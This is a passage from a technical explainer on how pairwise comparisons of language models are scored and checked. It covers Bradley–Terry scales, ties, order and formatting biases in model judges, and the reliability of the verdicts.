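Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using scores that the reward model computes from the prompt and the answer. These scores, called rewards, have the same arbitrary zero. An answer should beat answers to the same prompt that have lower rewards, but a reward above zero does not mean that the answer is acceptable.

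The unit of the scale depends on the judges. Suppose a second group of judges reads the same outputs from A and B more carefully and prefers A 90% of the time instead of 75%. The odds rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, and the gap doubles from 191 to 382 points, although no output has changed. In Thurstone's terms, the second group's impressions vary less, so the same difference in quality is larger relative to their spread. A 200-point lead therefore represents a different gap in quality among hurried volunteers than among specialists. Gaps will also widen if a site starts removing careless votes.

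Two evaluations can share a unit if both include the same pair of systems. If B leads C by 191 points in one and 382 in the other, halving the gaps in the second makes them comparable to those in the first. This works only if the judges value the same things and differ only in how noisy their choices are.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the model with a sensitivity γ_k for each judge k, so the gap u_A − u_B becomes γ_k(u_A − u_B). A judge with a large γ separates the systems sharply, while one with γ near zero chooses almost at random. Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts still don't determine the unit, because doubling every γ and halving every gap leaves all the predictions unchanged. They therefore set the average of log γ to zero, so a typical judge on that panel defines the unit,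 and the unit changes if the panel does.

In one panel of eight model judges, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. These values imply that the judges with the lowest and highest γ would be correct 51% and 98% of the time, respectively, on a pair that a judge with γ = 1 would decide correctly 75% of the time.

Besides stretching the scale, such differences can produce pooled verdicts that no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. Suppose half the judges flip coins, and the other half judge carefully, preferring A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Pooling their verdicts gives 70% for each step, from which Bradley–Terry predicts 84% for A against C. But if the careful judges fit the model perfectly, they prefer A to C about 99% of the time, while the coin-flippers do so 50% of the time, so the pooled result is only 74%.

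Xu and colleagues tested their correction with ten model judges and 20 models from Chatbot Arena. Allowing for sensitivity raised the panel's rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though its score of 0.728 was effectively tied with the 0.725 of Anthropic's Claude-v1. A high γ means that a judge's choices follow the ranking the panel produced, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not make the judge right. If most of the panel favors long answers, a judge that strongly favors them will get a high γ.

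*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) fits a separate set of scores for each judge. Judges can then disagree about the order as well as the size of the gaps, but the method needs enough verdicts from each judge.

### Erratic systems

Case V also assumes that every item's impressions vary by the same amount. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed how the scale can be wrong when they don't. He imagined three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. Judges prefer the second to the first 71% of the time, and the third to the second equally often. Under Case V, the two gaps in quality would be equal. But in his example, the spread of impressions for each specimen is 1.5 times that of the one before, so the gap between the second and third is 1.5 times the gap between the first and second.

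His other case matters more for AI systems. Specimens B and C are equally good on average, but judges' impressions of C vary much more. Against a weaker specimen A, B wins 90% or 95% of the time and C only 70% or 80%. When judges compare B and C directly, each wins half the time. A scale based only on comparisons with A would put B well above C.

An assistant that is brilliant on some prompts and poor on others resembles specimen C. If every system is compared with the same weak baseline, the erratic assistant looks worse than a steady one of equal average quality. If the baseline is stronger than both, the erratic one looks better, because only its occasional brilliant answers win. An evaluator who uses a single baseline should therefore check whether the order holds with a second one of different strength. Thurstone's later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*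 proposes a test of whether assuming equal spreads is good enough for a set of data.

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these models to Arena votes. Some versions let the spreads and correlations differ between chatbots, and that choice changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did. The chatbots near the top kept their places in every version, while lower-ranked ones moved more.

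### Ties

Neither basic model allows ties, yet ties made up 20.4% of the 1.37 million Arena comparisons that Ameli and colleagues analysed. The simplest remedies are to drop ties or to count each one as half a win for each side. Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry predict ties directly.

The 1967 Rao–Kupper model assumes a judge can't see a difference smaller than some threshold. A wins only if its impression is higher than B's by more than the threshold, and anything closer is a tie. Roger Davidson's 1970 model makes the chances of a win, a loss and a tie proportional to π_A, π_B and ν√(π_Aπ_B), where ν reflects how readily judges declare ties. In both models, ties are most common between evenly matched systems. Davidson's model also keeps the odds of a win against a loss at π_A to π_B, however many ties there are.

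The choice can change the size of a gap considerably. Suppose A beats B 60 times, loses 20 times and ties 20 times.

| Treatment of ties | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 147 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 156 points |
| Davidson | 191 points |
| Ties dropped | 191 points |

The way ties are counted usually affects the order of the systems less than it affects the gaps between their scores. Xu and colleagues counted ties as half wins, then repeated the analysis without ties, and the rankings hardly changed. An evaluator who reports gaps in points still needs to state how ties were counted, or readers may mistake a change in the counting for progress.

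Both tie models in their original form use a single number for how readily ties occur. Ameli and colleagues found that this fits Arena votes badly, with errors above 10% on ties, and that letting the number depend on the two systems reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Two systems that write nearly identical answers will probably tie more often than two equally good systems with different styles. Judges also differ in how readily they declare ties. *EigenBench* (2025), which uses models to judge how well other models' behaviour fits a written set of values, gives each judge a separate tie number in Davidson's model.

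Counting Arena's "both are bad" votes as ordinary ties discards the dissatisfaction they record.

### Systems that never met and systems that never lost

A scale can rank two systems relative to each other even if no judge has compared them, as it did with A and C. The Arena data that Ameli and colleagues used covered 129 models, which make 8,256 possible pairs, but judges had compared only 3,455 of those pairs. The models in the remaining pairs can still be compared by their scores, which link them through chains of shared opponents.

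Two models' scores can be compared only if a chain of comparisons links the models. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, adding 500 points to the scores of both C and D would not change the probability of any of their verdicts, so the data contain no information about whether A is better than C. This can happen when a company tests its new models only against each other. A program may still print all four scores in one list, but its settings determine how the two pairs are ordered relative to each other. Xu and colleagues checked that chains of comparisons linked all their models before they fitted any scores.

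The comparisons that link systems must also measure the same thing. If A is compared with B only on coding prompts, and B with C only on poems, the predicted result for A against C mixes coding skill with poetry skill and describes neither. Giving every pair the same mix of prompts avoids this. Fang and colleagues add that the usual analysis treats the choice of which systems to compare as unrelated to how good they are, though the two may be related in practice.

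Even a connected set of comparisons can fail to give finite scores. Suppose A wins all ten of its comparisons with B and is compared with no other system. The probability of that record is 39% if the gap between their scores is 400 points, 91% if it is 800 and 99% if it is 1,200. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. This is not evidence of an enormous lead, because a system with a true win rate of 75% would win ten in a row about once in 18 attempts.

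The mathematician Lester Ford worked out the exact condition for finite gaps between scores in 1957. For every way of dividing the systems into two groups, each group must contain a system that has beaten one in the other. The condition fails if a system has won or lost every comparison. It also fails if three new models beat all the older ones every time, even if the models within each group have beaten each other. The gaps within each group are then finite, but the gap between the groups is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. Thurstone's model has the same problem, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

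Software rarely reports an infinite score. It may stop after a fixed number of steps and print whatever large number it has reached. Many programs instead penalize extreme scores or use a prior, a starting assumption that the systems are not too far apart. Adding a fraction of a win to each side has a similar effect. These remedies always give a finite score, but for an unbeaten system that score depends mostly on the remedy. With ten wins and no losses, adding half a win to each side gives a gap of 529 points, while adding a tenth of a win gives 802.

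The better remedy is to compare the unbeaten system with stronger opponents until it loses a few times. If no stronger opponent exists, the evaluator can report the record, ten wins out of ten, and say that the size of its lead is unknown.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that the systems fall in a single order. For the 129 Arena models, it reduces 8,256 possible win rates to 128 gaps between scores, which cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. It assumes that being shown first gives an output no advantage, though an evaluator can add a term for presentation order, as sports statisticians do for home advantage. It also assumes that verdicts are independent. Fifty verdicts on answers to one prompt are not, and treating them as if they came from fifty prompts makes a score look more certain than it is.

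## Finding and removing position, length and formatting effects

Psychologists knew that order could affect comparisons well before Thurstone built a scale from them. In the mid-nineteenth century Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, found in experiments with lifted weights that people's judgments depended partly on which weight they lifted first. A person lifting the second weight has to compare it with a memory of the first.

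People comparing two texts on a screen can look back and forth between them, and on average they show almost no order effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena backed by the French government. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of them. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the annotators had a preference, they chose the left-hand version 51% of the time.

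Model judges are much more sensitive to order. Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023) that the order of the answers could change how models ranked, and Lin Shi and colleagues studied the effect systematically in 2024. Newer judges still show it. Ai and colleagues gave their advertisement pairs to eight model judges in both orders and counted how often swapping the order changed which text a judge preferred, including changes to or from a tie. Averaged over six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly, the rate was 31%. The most consistent judge, Grok 4.1, had a rate of 24%.

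Other studies have found a wide range of rates. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare research proposals, and in 250 of 1,200 pairs, neither proposal won in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of edited images, and the worst, Qwen3.5-Plus, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on two sets of text answers.

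| Judge | What it compared | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Advertisement placement, overall preference | 13% with the ad labelled, 23% without | Ai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 24% and 27% | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 28% and 33% | Ai and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Same | 40% and 45% | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Research proposals | 21% | Wang and colleagues |
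| Qwen3.5-Plus | Edited images | 61% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers from JudgeBench | 37% | Shaik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers from MT-Bench | 17% | Shaik and colleagues |

The swap rate depends on the material as well as the judge, as the two rows for Qwen3-8B show. Evaluators therefore can't take a judge's swap rate from someone else's study, and have to swap the order of the outputs in at least a sample of their own pairs.

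### Telling an order effect from noise

A judge whose verdicts are partly random will also sometimes contradict itself when the two answers swap positions. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time in either order, and each verdict is independent. Its two verdicts on the same pair will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. For accuracy p, the rate is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%.

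*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this 50% ceiling as a test. Its judges came from four families of older open models, and swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of those from Gemma 2. Independent noise can't produce rates above 50%, but a bias toward whichever answer comes first can. A rate below 50% doesn't by itself show whether the judges have this bias.

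Repeating some comparisons in the same order gives a better test. Huang and colleagues found that when they did this, the share of verdicts that reversed ranged from 1.0% to 10.5% depending on the judge. Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest rate, so noise explains little of its 60.9%. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, and no verdict changed. When they swapped the order of the answers, between 19 and 47 verdicts changed.

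Consistency on identical repeats doesn't show whether a judge has position bias, since a judge that always picks the second answer is perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, reports that high consistency on repeats often hides severe position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to be an example. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), it compared the same answers ten times per prompt and gave the same verdict all ten times on at least 76% of prompts. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs on which Haiku's choice depended on the order. Haiku chose the text shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the text shown first in both orders for only one.

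### Balancing the order

Suppose system A beats system B 70% of the time when its answer comes first and 50% when its answer comes second. An evaluator who always puts A first will report a win rate of 70%. Choosing the order at random lowers the expected win rate to 60%, because each system then has the advantage of coming first half the time.

Choosing the order by coin flip can still put one system first more often than the other. If A happens to come first in 60 of 100 comparisons, its expected win rate is 62%. Putting each system first in exactly half the comparisons avoids this imbalance without requiring more comparisons. But under either method the judge sees each pair only once, so we can't tell which verdicts depended on the order.

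To find verdicts that change when the outputs swap places, the evaluator must have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. Evaluators usually then average the two verdicts, so a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as half a win for each system. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first but hides how many pairs had conflicting verdicts. The table shows two imaginary judges, both of which prefer A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The steady judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt in the same order, and never favours the second position. The noisy judge makes each decision independently.

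| Result over both orders | Steady judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 50% of prompts | 35% |
| B wins both times | 30% | 15% |
| The winner changes | 20% | 50% |
| A's win rate, averaged over both orders | 60% | 60% |
| A's win rate among stable pairs only | 62.5% | 70% |

Averaging gives a 60% win rate with both judges, although one of them gave no stable verdict on half the prompts. The share of unstable pairs belongs in the report next to the win rate.

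Another option is to keep only the stable verdicts, as Wang and colleagues did for their ranking. Results from Shaik and colleagues give this some support. Their judges' original verdicts matched the reference labels on 60% to 69% of stable pairs, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs where the swap changed the winner. Discarding unstable pairs thus removes many verdicts that are little better than guesses.

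Keeping only stable pairs also makes the winner look stronger, because the close contests drop out. With the noisy judge, A's lead in log-odds doubles from 0.42 to 0.85. The remaining sample can differ from the original in other ways. Awuni and colleagues measured how much extra support judges gave to answers from their own model family. It was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 over stable pairs. Part of the increase came from a change in the mix of judges, since Qwen supplied many more stable pairs than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues do not treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate.

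Wang and colleagues guarded against this by putting the 250 unstable pairs back in two ways. First they counted the pairs as ties, which left the ranking of the four models unchanged. Then they resolved each pair in whichever way would disrupt the ranking most. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still finished above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the order within each group could change. An evaluator can run both checks without further judging.

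When a judge sees each pair in both orders, the standard error should be calculated from the average of the two verdicts on each pair. With 100 prompts there are 200 verdicts, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points on a win rate of 60%. For the steady judge in the table, the correct figure is 4.4, because the second verdict on a prompt mostly repeats the first. Verdicts on different pairs can also be correlated if the pairs come from the same prompt. Wang and colleagues took six pairs from each of 200 prompts, and their confidence intervals widened by 11% to 27% when they allowed for this.

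When judging every pair twice is too expensive, it helps to predict which verdicts will flip if the order is swapped. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, the classifier rated the flipped pair as higher risk 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The method needs access to the judge's internals, so it can't be used with closed models, and they still recommend swapping a sample of pairs in any new setting.

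### Adding an order term

Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to estimate the order effect together with the scores. Leaving ties aside, their extension adds one number, δ, to the gap between the systems:

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B + δ))

When A comes second, δ is subtracted instead. A positive δ means that the first position is an advantage. In the example, a 70% win rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a 50% win rate to log-odds of 0, so

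(u_A − u_B) + δ = 0.85

(u_A − u_B) − δ = 0

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives 0.42 for both the gap between A and B and the order effect δ, so coming first helps an answer as much as A's advantage over B does. With δ set to zero, the gap gives A an order-free win rate of 60.4%.

The order-free win rate is almost the same as the plain average here, but the two differ more when the order effect is large. If A wins 95% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second, the average is 67.5% and the order-free win rate is 78%. The average describes the judge's actual verdicts, while the order-free rate estimates how often the judge would prefer A if order had no effect. That estimate assumes that order shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every pair.

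Estimating the order term δ requires each system to come first in some comparisons, but it doesn't require judging every pair in both orders. If A always comes first, the verdicts reflect only the sum of the gap and δ, so the two cannot be separated. In *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*, Meng, Le and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare computer-security rules written by different methods. They balanced the order across 9,000 comparisons, fitted the order term together with the scores, and set it to zero before calculating win rates. This approach takes half as many judgments as judging every pair in both orders, but it doesn't identify the pairs whose verdict changes with the order.

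Ai and colleagues fitted an order term for each of their judges. For labelled advertisements, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was −0.87, which means that when it picks a winner between two equally good versions, it chooses the first only 30% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first version. GPT-5.4's order term was close to zero, yet swapping the versions changed 13% to 23% of its overall verdicts. Either those changes were noise, or the order helped the first version in some pairs and the second in others. An order term near zero is compatible with both, so an evaluator should also report how often swapping the versions changes the verdict.

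### Length and formatting as regressions

A judge can pass a swap test and still respond to superficial features. Of the five judges Huang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable when the images swapped positions. But its ratings also shifted the most when the researchers made changes that didn't affect the quality of the edit, though they varied considerably even without any changes.

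Length and formatting are harder to correct for than position. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their content, so the better one should win in both orders. But a longer answer may be longer because it has more in it, so correcting for length may also remove a real difference in quality.

The common correction is a regression. AlpacaEval is a test in which a model judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues predict the verdict from the system's identity and the difference in length between the two answers. They then calculate the win rate the system would have if that difference were zero. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adapted the method to Arena in *Does Style Matter?* (2024), adding markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to length. The model resembles the one for order:

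P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The regression can estimate the weights separately from the scores because the same system writes longer answers on some prompts than on others.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's answers always contain one standard deviation more bold text. If that much bold text raises the odds of winning by 11%, it accounts for ln 1.11 = 0.10 of the gap. Subtracting it leaves a gap of about 0.30, so A's win rate after controlling for bold text is 57.5%.

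The 11% comes from Zilinskas and colleagues' study of Compar:IA votes, which covers 116 models. They reconstructed the text on the screen at each vote and left out ties. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference raised the odds of winning, with the model's identity included in every regression.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
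|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because long answers tend to combine headings, lists and bold text, and the estimate for a feature fitted alone includes the effects of the features that occur with it. In the full regression, length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds. The largest positive figure was 16.8%, for variety of vocabulary within a moving window of 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on an answer's length.

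For two evenly matched models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. Together, such small effects can still move a model a long way in a ranking of 116 models. Controlling for all the features moved 36 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which controls for style by default, GPT-5.3 ranked first in July 2026, compared with 47th when the control was turned off.

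### Whether the correction helps

It is weak evidence for the controlled ranking that GPT-5.3 looks more plausible in first place than in 47th, because that judgment assumes what the ranking is supposed to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. One of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one scale and covered 38 of the models. The raw ranking correlated with it at 0.72, the ranking controlled for formatting at 0.70, and the fully controlled ranking at 0.64.

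In Epoch's comparison, controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks and slightly raised its agreement with LMArena's rankings, but each of these differences was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that the control moved furthest on the public leaderboard. These results give no reason to treat the controlled ranking as more accurate, though they don't show that the control does harm.

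A regression that adjusts for formatting can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose a model writes well-organized answers with headings on subjects it handles well, and vague paragraphs on the rest. Voters prefer the first kind for its content, but the regression has no measure of content, so it attributes the wins to the headings. Including the model's identity doesn't help, because the pattern occurs among the answers of a single model. The adjustment then lowers the score of a model that handles many subjects well, because more of its answers have headings.

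In the Compar:IA votes, longer answers seem to win partly because they contain more useful content, at least up to a point. A standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This is plausibly because short answers often leave out something the user needed, while long ones seldom do. A correction that uses a single weight for length will therefore adjust some comparisons too much and others too little.

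*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which the longer answer added only padding and pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer. On the padded pairs, some judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer answer, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On the truncated pairs, every judge chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time. A blanket length penalty would have been wrong for every judge on the truncated pairs, and on the padded pairs it would have strengthened Claude's existing preference for shorter answers. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for length in any of its 21 judges, so an evaluator should test for length bias before correcting it.

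### Changing only the format

An experiment can show whether format itself changes a judge's choice, which the regression can't. The evaluator takes one answer, makes a second version that differs only in format, and has the judge compare them. Since the content is the same, any consistent preference comes from the format. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested citations this way, adding source labels and displays of evidence to 200 answers to factual questions without changing their substance. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, although the judges could have declared a tie. Source labels alone produced much of the preference, and extra length did not account for it.

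Zhao and colleagues then told the judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations. This worked on the identical answers, which the judges now called ties. But the researchers also tested pairs in which the plain answer gave a complete chain of reasoning and the answer with citations left out a step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 such pairs, yet under the strict instructions the judges called many of these pairs ties as well. The judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a check on correctness would not have revealed this problem.

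A different procedure avoided most of the damage. One model call removed the citations and source labels from both answers and recorded what each had argued and left out. A second call compared the results. The judges then picked the better plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. Anyone who corrects a judge for a bias should test it both on pairs that ought to tie and on pairs with a known difference in quality.

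The experiment isolates an effect only if nothing else changed. Adding headings can mean reordering the text, and a model asked to shorten an answer may drop a caveat. Huang and colleagues checked their altered images with other models and with human annotators. One alteration, an enlarged inset of the edited area, gave ambiguous results, so they excluded it from their totals.

Even a clean experiment measures the effect for only one judge and one kind of material. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas run such tests on their own visitors and, in the meantime, publish raw and controlled rankings side by side. The difference between a model's two ranks shows how much its rank depends on the correction.

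Experiments can't decide whether formatting should count, because that depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well an answer fits the user's needs, headings that help someone find the right paragraph are part of the answer's quality, and removing their effect makes the measurement worse. The same headings are a distraction when the comparison is about which answer is correct.

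## Checking whether the result would repeat

After balancing the order and testing for formatting effects, an evaluator still has only one set of verdicts, from particular judges on particular prompts. To find out whether another set would lead to the same conclusion, the evaluator has to answer four separate questions, each with its own measure.

| Question | What the evaluator changes | Measure |
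|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat itself? | Nothing | Share of repeated verdicts that differ |
| Do judges agree? | The judge | Agreement corrected for chance |
| Would new prompts give the same ranking? | The prompts | A confidence interval that treats each prompt as one unit, or the correlation between scores from two halves of the prompts |
| Would a few changed votes alter it? | A handful of votes | The smallest number of changes found that alters the ranking |

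### Asking the same judge again

Model judges usually generate text with some randomness, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate across pairs was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs with a rate above 20%.

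Both answers in each pair were good, so the rate should be lower when one answer is clearly better. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which may have caused some of the changes. Setting the judges' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, lowered the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons.

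Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more repeatable, but each added run helps less. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs to 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. A judge that splits 28 to 22 on a pair can barely tell the answers apart, so an evaluator may do better to record a tie than to run the judge again. The majority verdict can also depend on the wording of the instructions. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

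### Agreement between judges

Suppose two judges compare a new assistant with an old one on 100 prompts and agree on 85. If each judge picks the new assistant 90 times, they would agree on about 82 prompts even if their choices were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two judges agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17.

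Kappa depends on how the evaluator labels the verdicts. Suppose the evaluator shows the answers in random order and records the same choices as "first answer" or "second answer". Each judge then picks the first answer about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa rises to 0.70. Both figures are correct, but the higher one includes the judges' agreement that the new assistant is usually better, while the lower one measures only their agreement on which prompts are the exceptions. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 pairs, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51.

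How a study treats ties matters as much as how it corrects for chance. According to *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, the human judges in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study agreed about 81% of the time without ties but only 63% when a tie counted as a separate verdict. Pairs of *MindTailor*'s own three model judges showed a similar gap, agreeing 82% to 91% of the time without ties and 66% to 76% with them.

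*Reliability without Validity* reports that correcting for chance reduces agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by at least 33 points for all 21 of its judges. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement was 84.9% and kappa only 0.51. Chance can't account for a drop that large. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one in three, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called ties and the kappa apparently includes them. On the same assumption, the human judges' 63% agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44. A kappa near 0.5 is therefore roughly what people achieve with each other on this material, even though it looks poor.

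A judge's agreement with the labels on one set of prompts is also a weak guide to its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench (0.465) but one of the lowest on JudgeBench (0.283), where the labels mark the objectively correct answer.

For more than two judges, or more than two runs of one judge, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in a similar way. The most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* had an alpha of 0.563 across its own runs on MT-Bench, well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly accept as good agreement.

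### Sampling error and new prompts

Even consistent judges would give a somewhat different win rate on a new set of prompts. Suppose a system wins 55% of 400 independent comparisons. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 60%. The system's lead is about 35 Elo points, with an interval from about 1 to 70.

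Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many comparisons. A system that wins 52% of the time needs about 2,400 comparisons before its interval excludes 50%.

This calculation fails with small samples. If a system wins 20 comparisons out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the simple formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

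The formula also requires independent comparisons, and several votes on one prompt are not independent. Suppose the 400 votes come from 80 prompts with five voters each. If system B misread the question on one prompt, all five voters will probably choose A, and the last four votes add little to the first. The "design effect" is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of the win rate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which comes from survey sampling:

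design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. Dividing 400 by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

| Correlation between votes on a prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes | 95% interval for a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 50% to 60% |
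| 0.2 | 1.8 | 222 | 48% to 62% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 133 | 47% to 63% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 80 | 44% to 66% |

More votes on the same prompts can't fully make up for the small number of prompts. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited votes on those 80 prompts would give only as much information as 160 independent votes. An evaluator who can collect 400 human votes learns most about how two systems compare in general by getting one vote on each of 400 prompts. Several votes per prompt are still useful for measuring agreement between judges.

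As with swapped pairs, the simplest correction is to average the verdicts on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 80 averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which adjust for how strongly votes on the same prompt are correlated. If the votes are unrelated, the result is the same as for independent votes, and if they always match, each prompt counts as one observation. *GYROval* warns that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters.

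Evaluators usually use a bootstrap to get intervals for Bradley–Terry scores. They draw 80 prompts at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, keep all the votes on each prompt drawn, and refit the scores. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a system's scores form its interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way for data that need it, such as repeated runs on one question. Votes by the same person can also form clusters if a few visitors cast many of a site's votes.

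A more direct check is to split the prompts randomly into two halves, fit scores to each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Neither this check nor the interval shows whether the result would repeat on a different kind of prompt. If all 80 prompts are about coding, the interval describes what would happen with another 80 coding prompts.

### Reliability of a whole scale

Education researchers apply the same split to judges. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected the raw verdicts from 101 sets of human comparisons, mostly of students' work. They randomly divided the judges of each set into two groups, fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each group's verdicts, and correlated the two groups' scores. They repeated this 100 times and took the median correlation, called the split-halves reliability.

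This measure tends to be too low because each half has only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates what the correlation r would be with all the data. The median split-halves reliability across the 101 sets was 0.79, which the formula raises to 0.88. Kinnear and colleagues note that the formula was designed for tests made up of separate questions, so it gives only an approximation here.

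Most studies report scale separation reliability instead, which doesn't require splitting the judges. Fitted scores vary partly because the items differ in quality and partly because of estimation error. The coefficient is the share of the variance that is not due to estimation error:

reliability = (variance of the scores − mean squared error) / variance of the scores

The mean squared error is the average of the squared standard errors of the scores. If the scores have a variance of 1.0 and a mean squared error of 0.2, reliability is (1.0 − 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.8.

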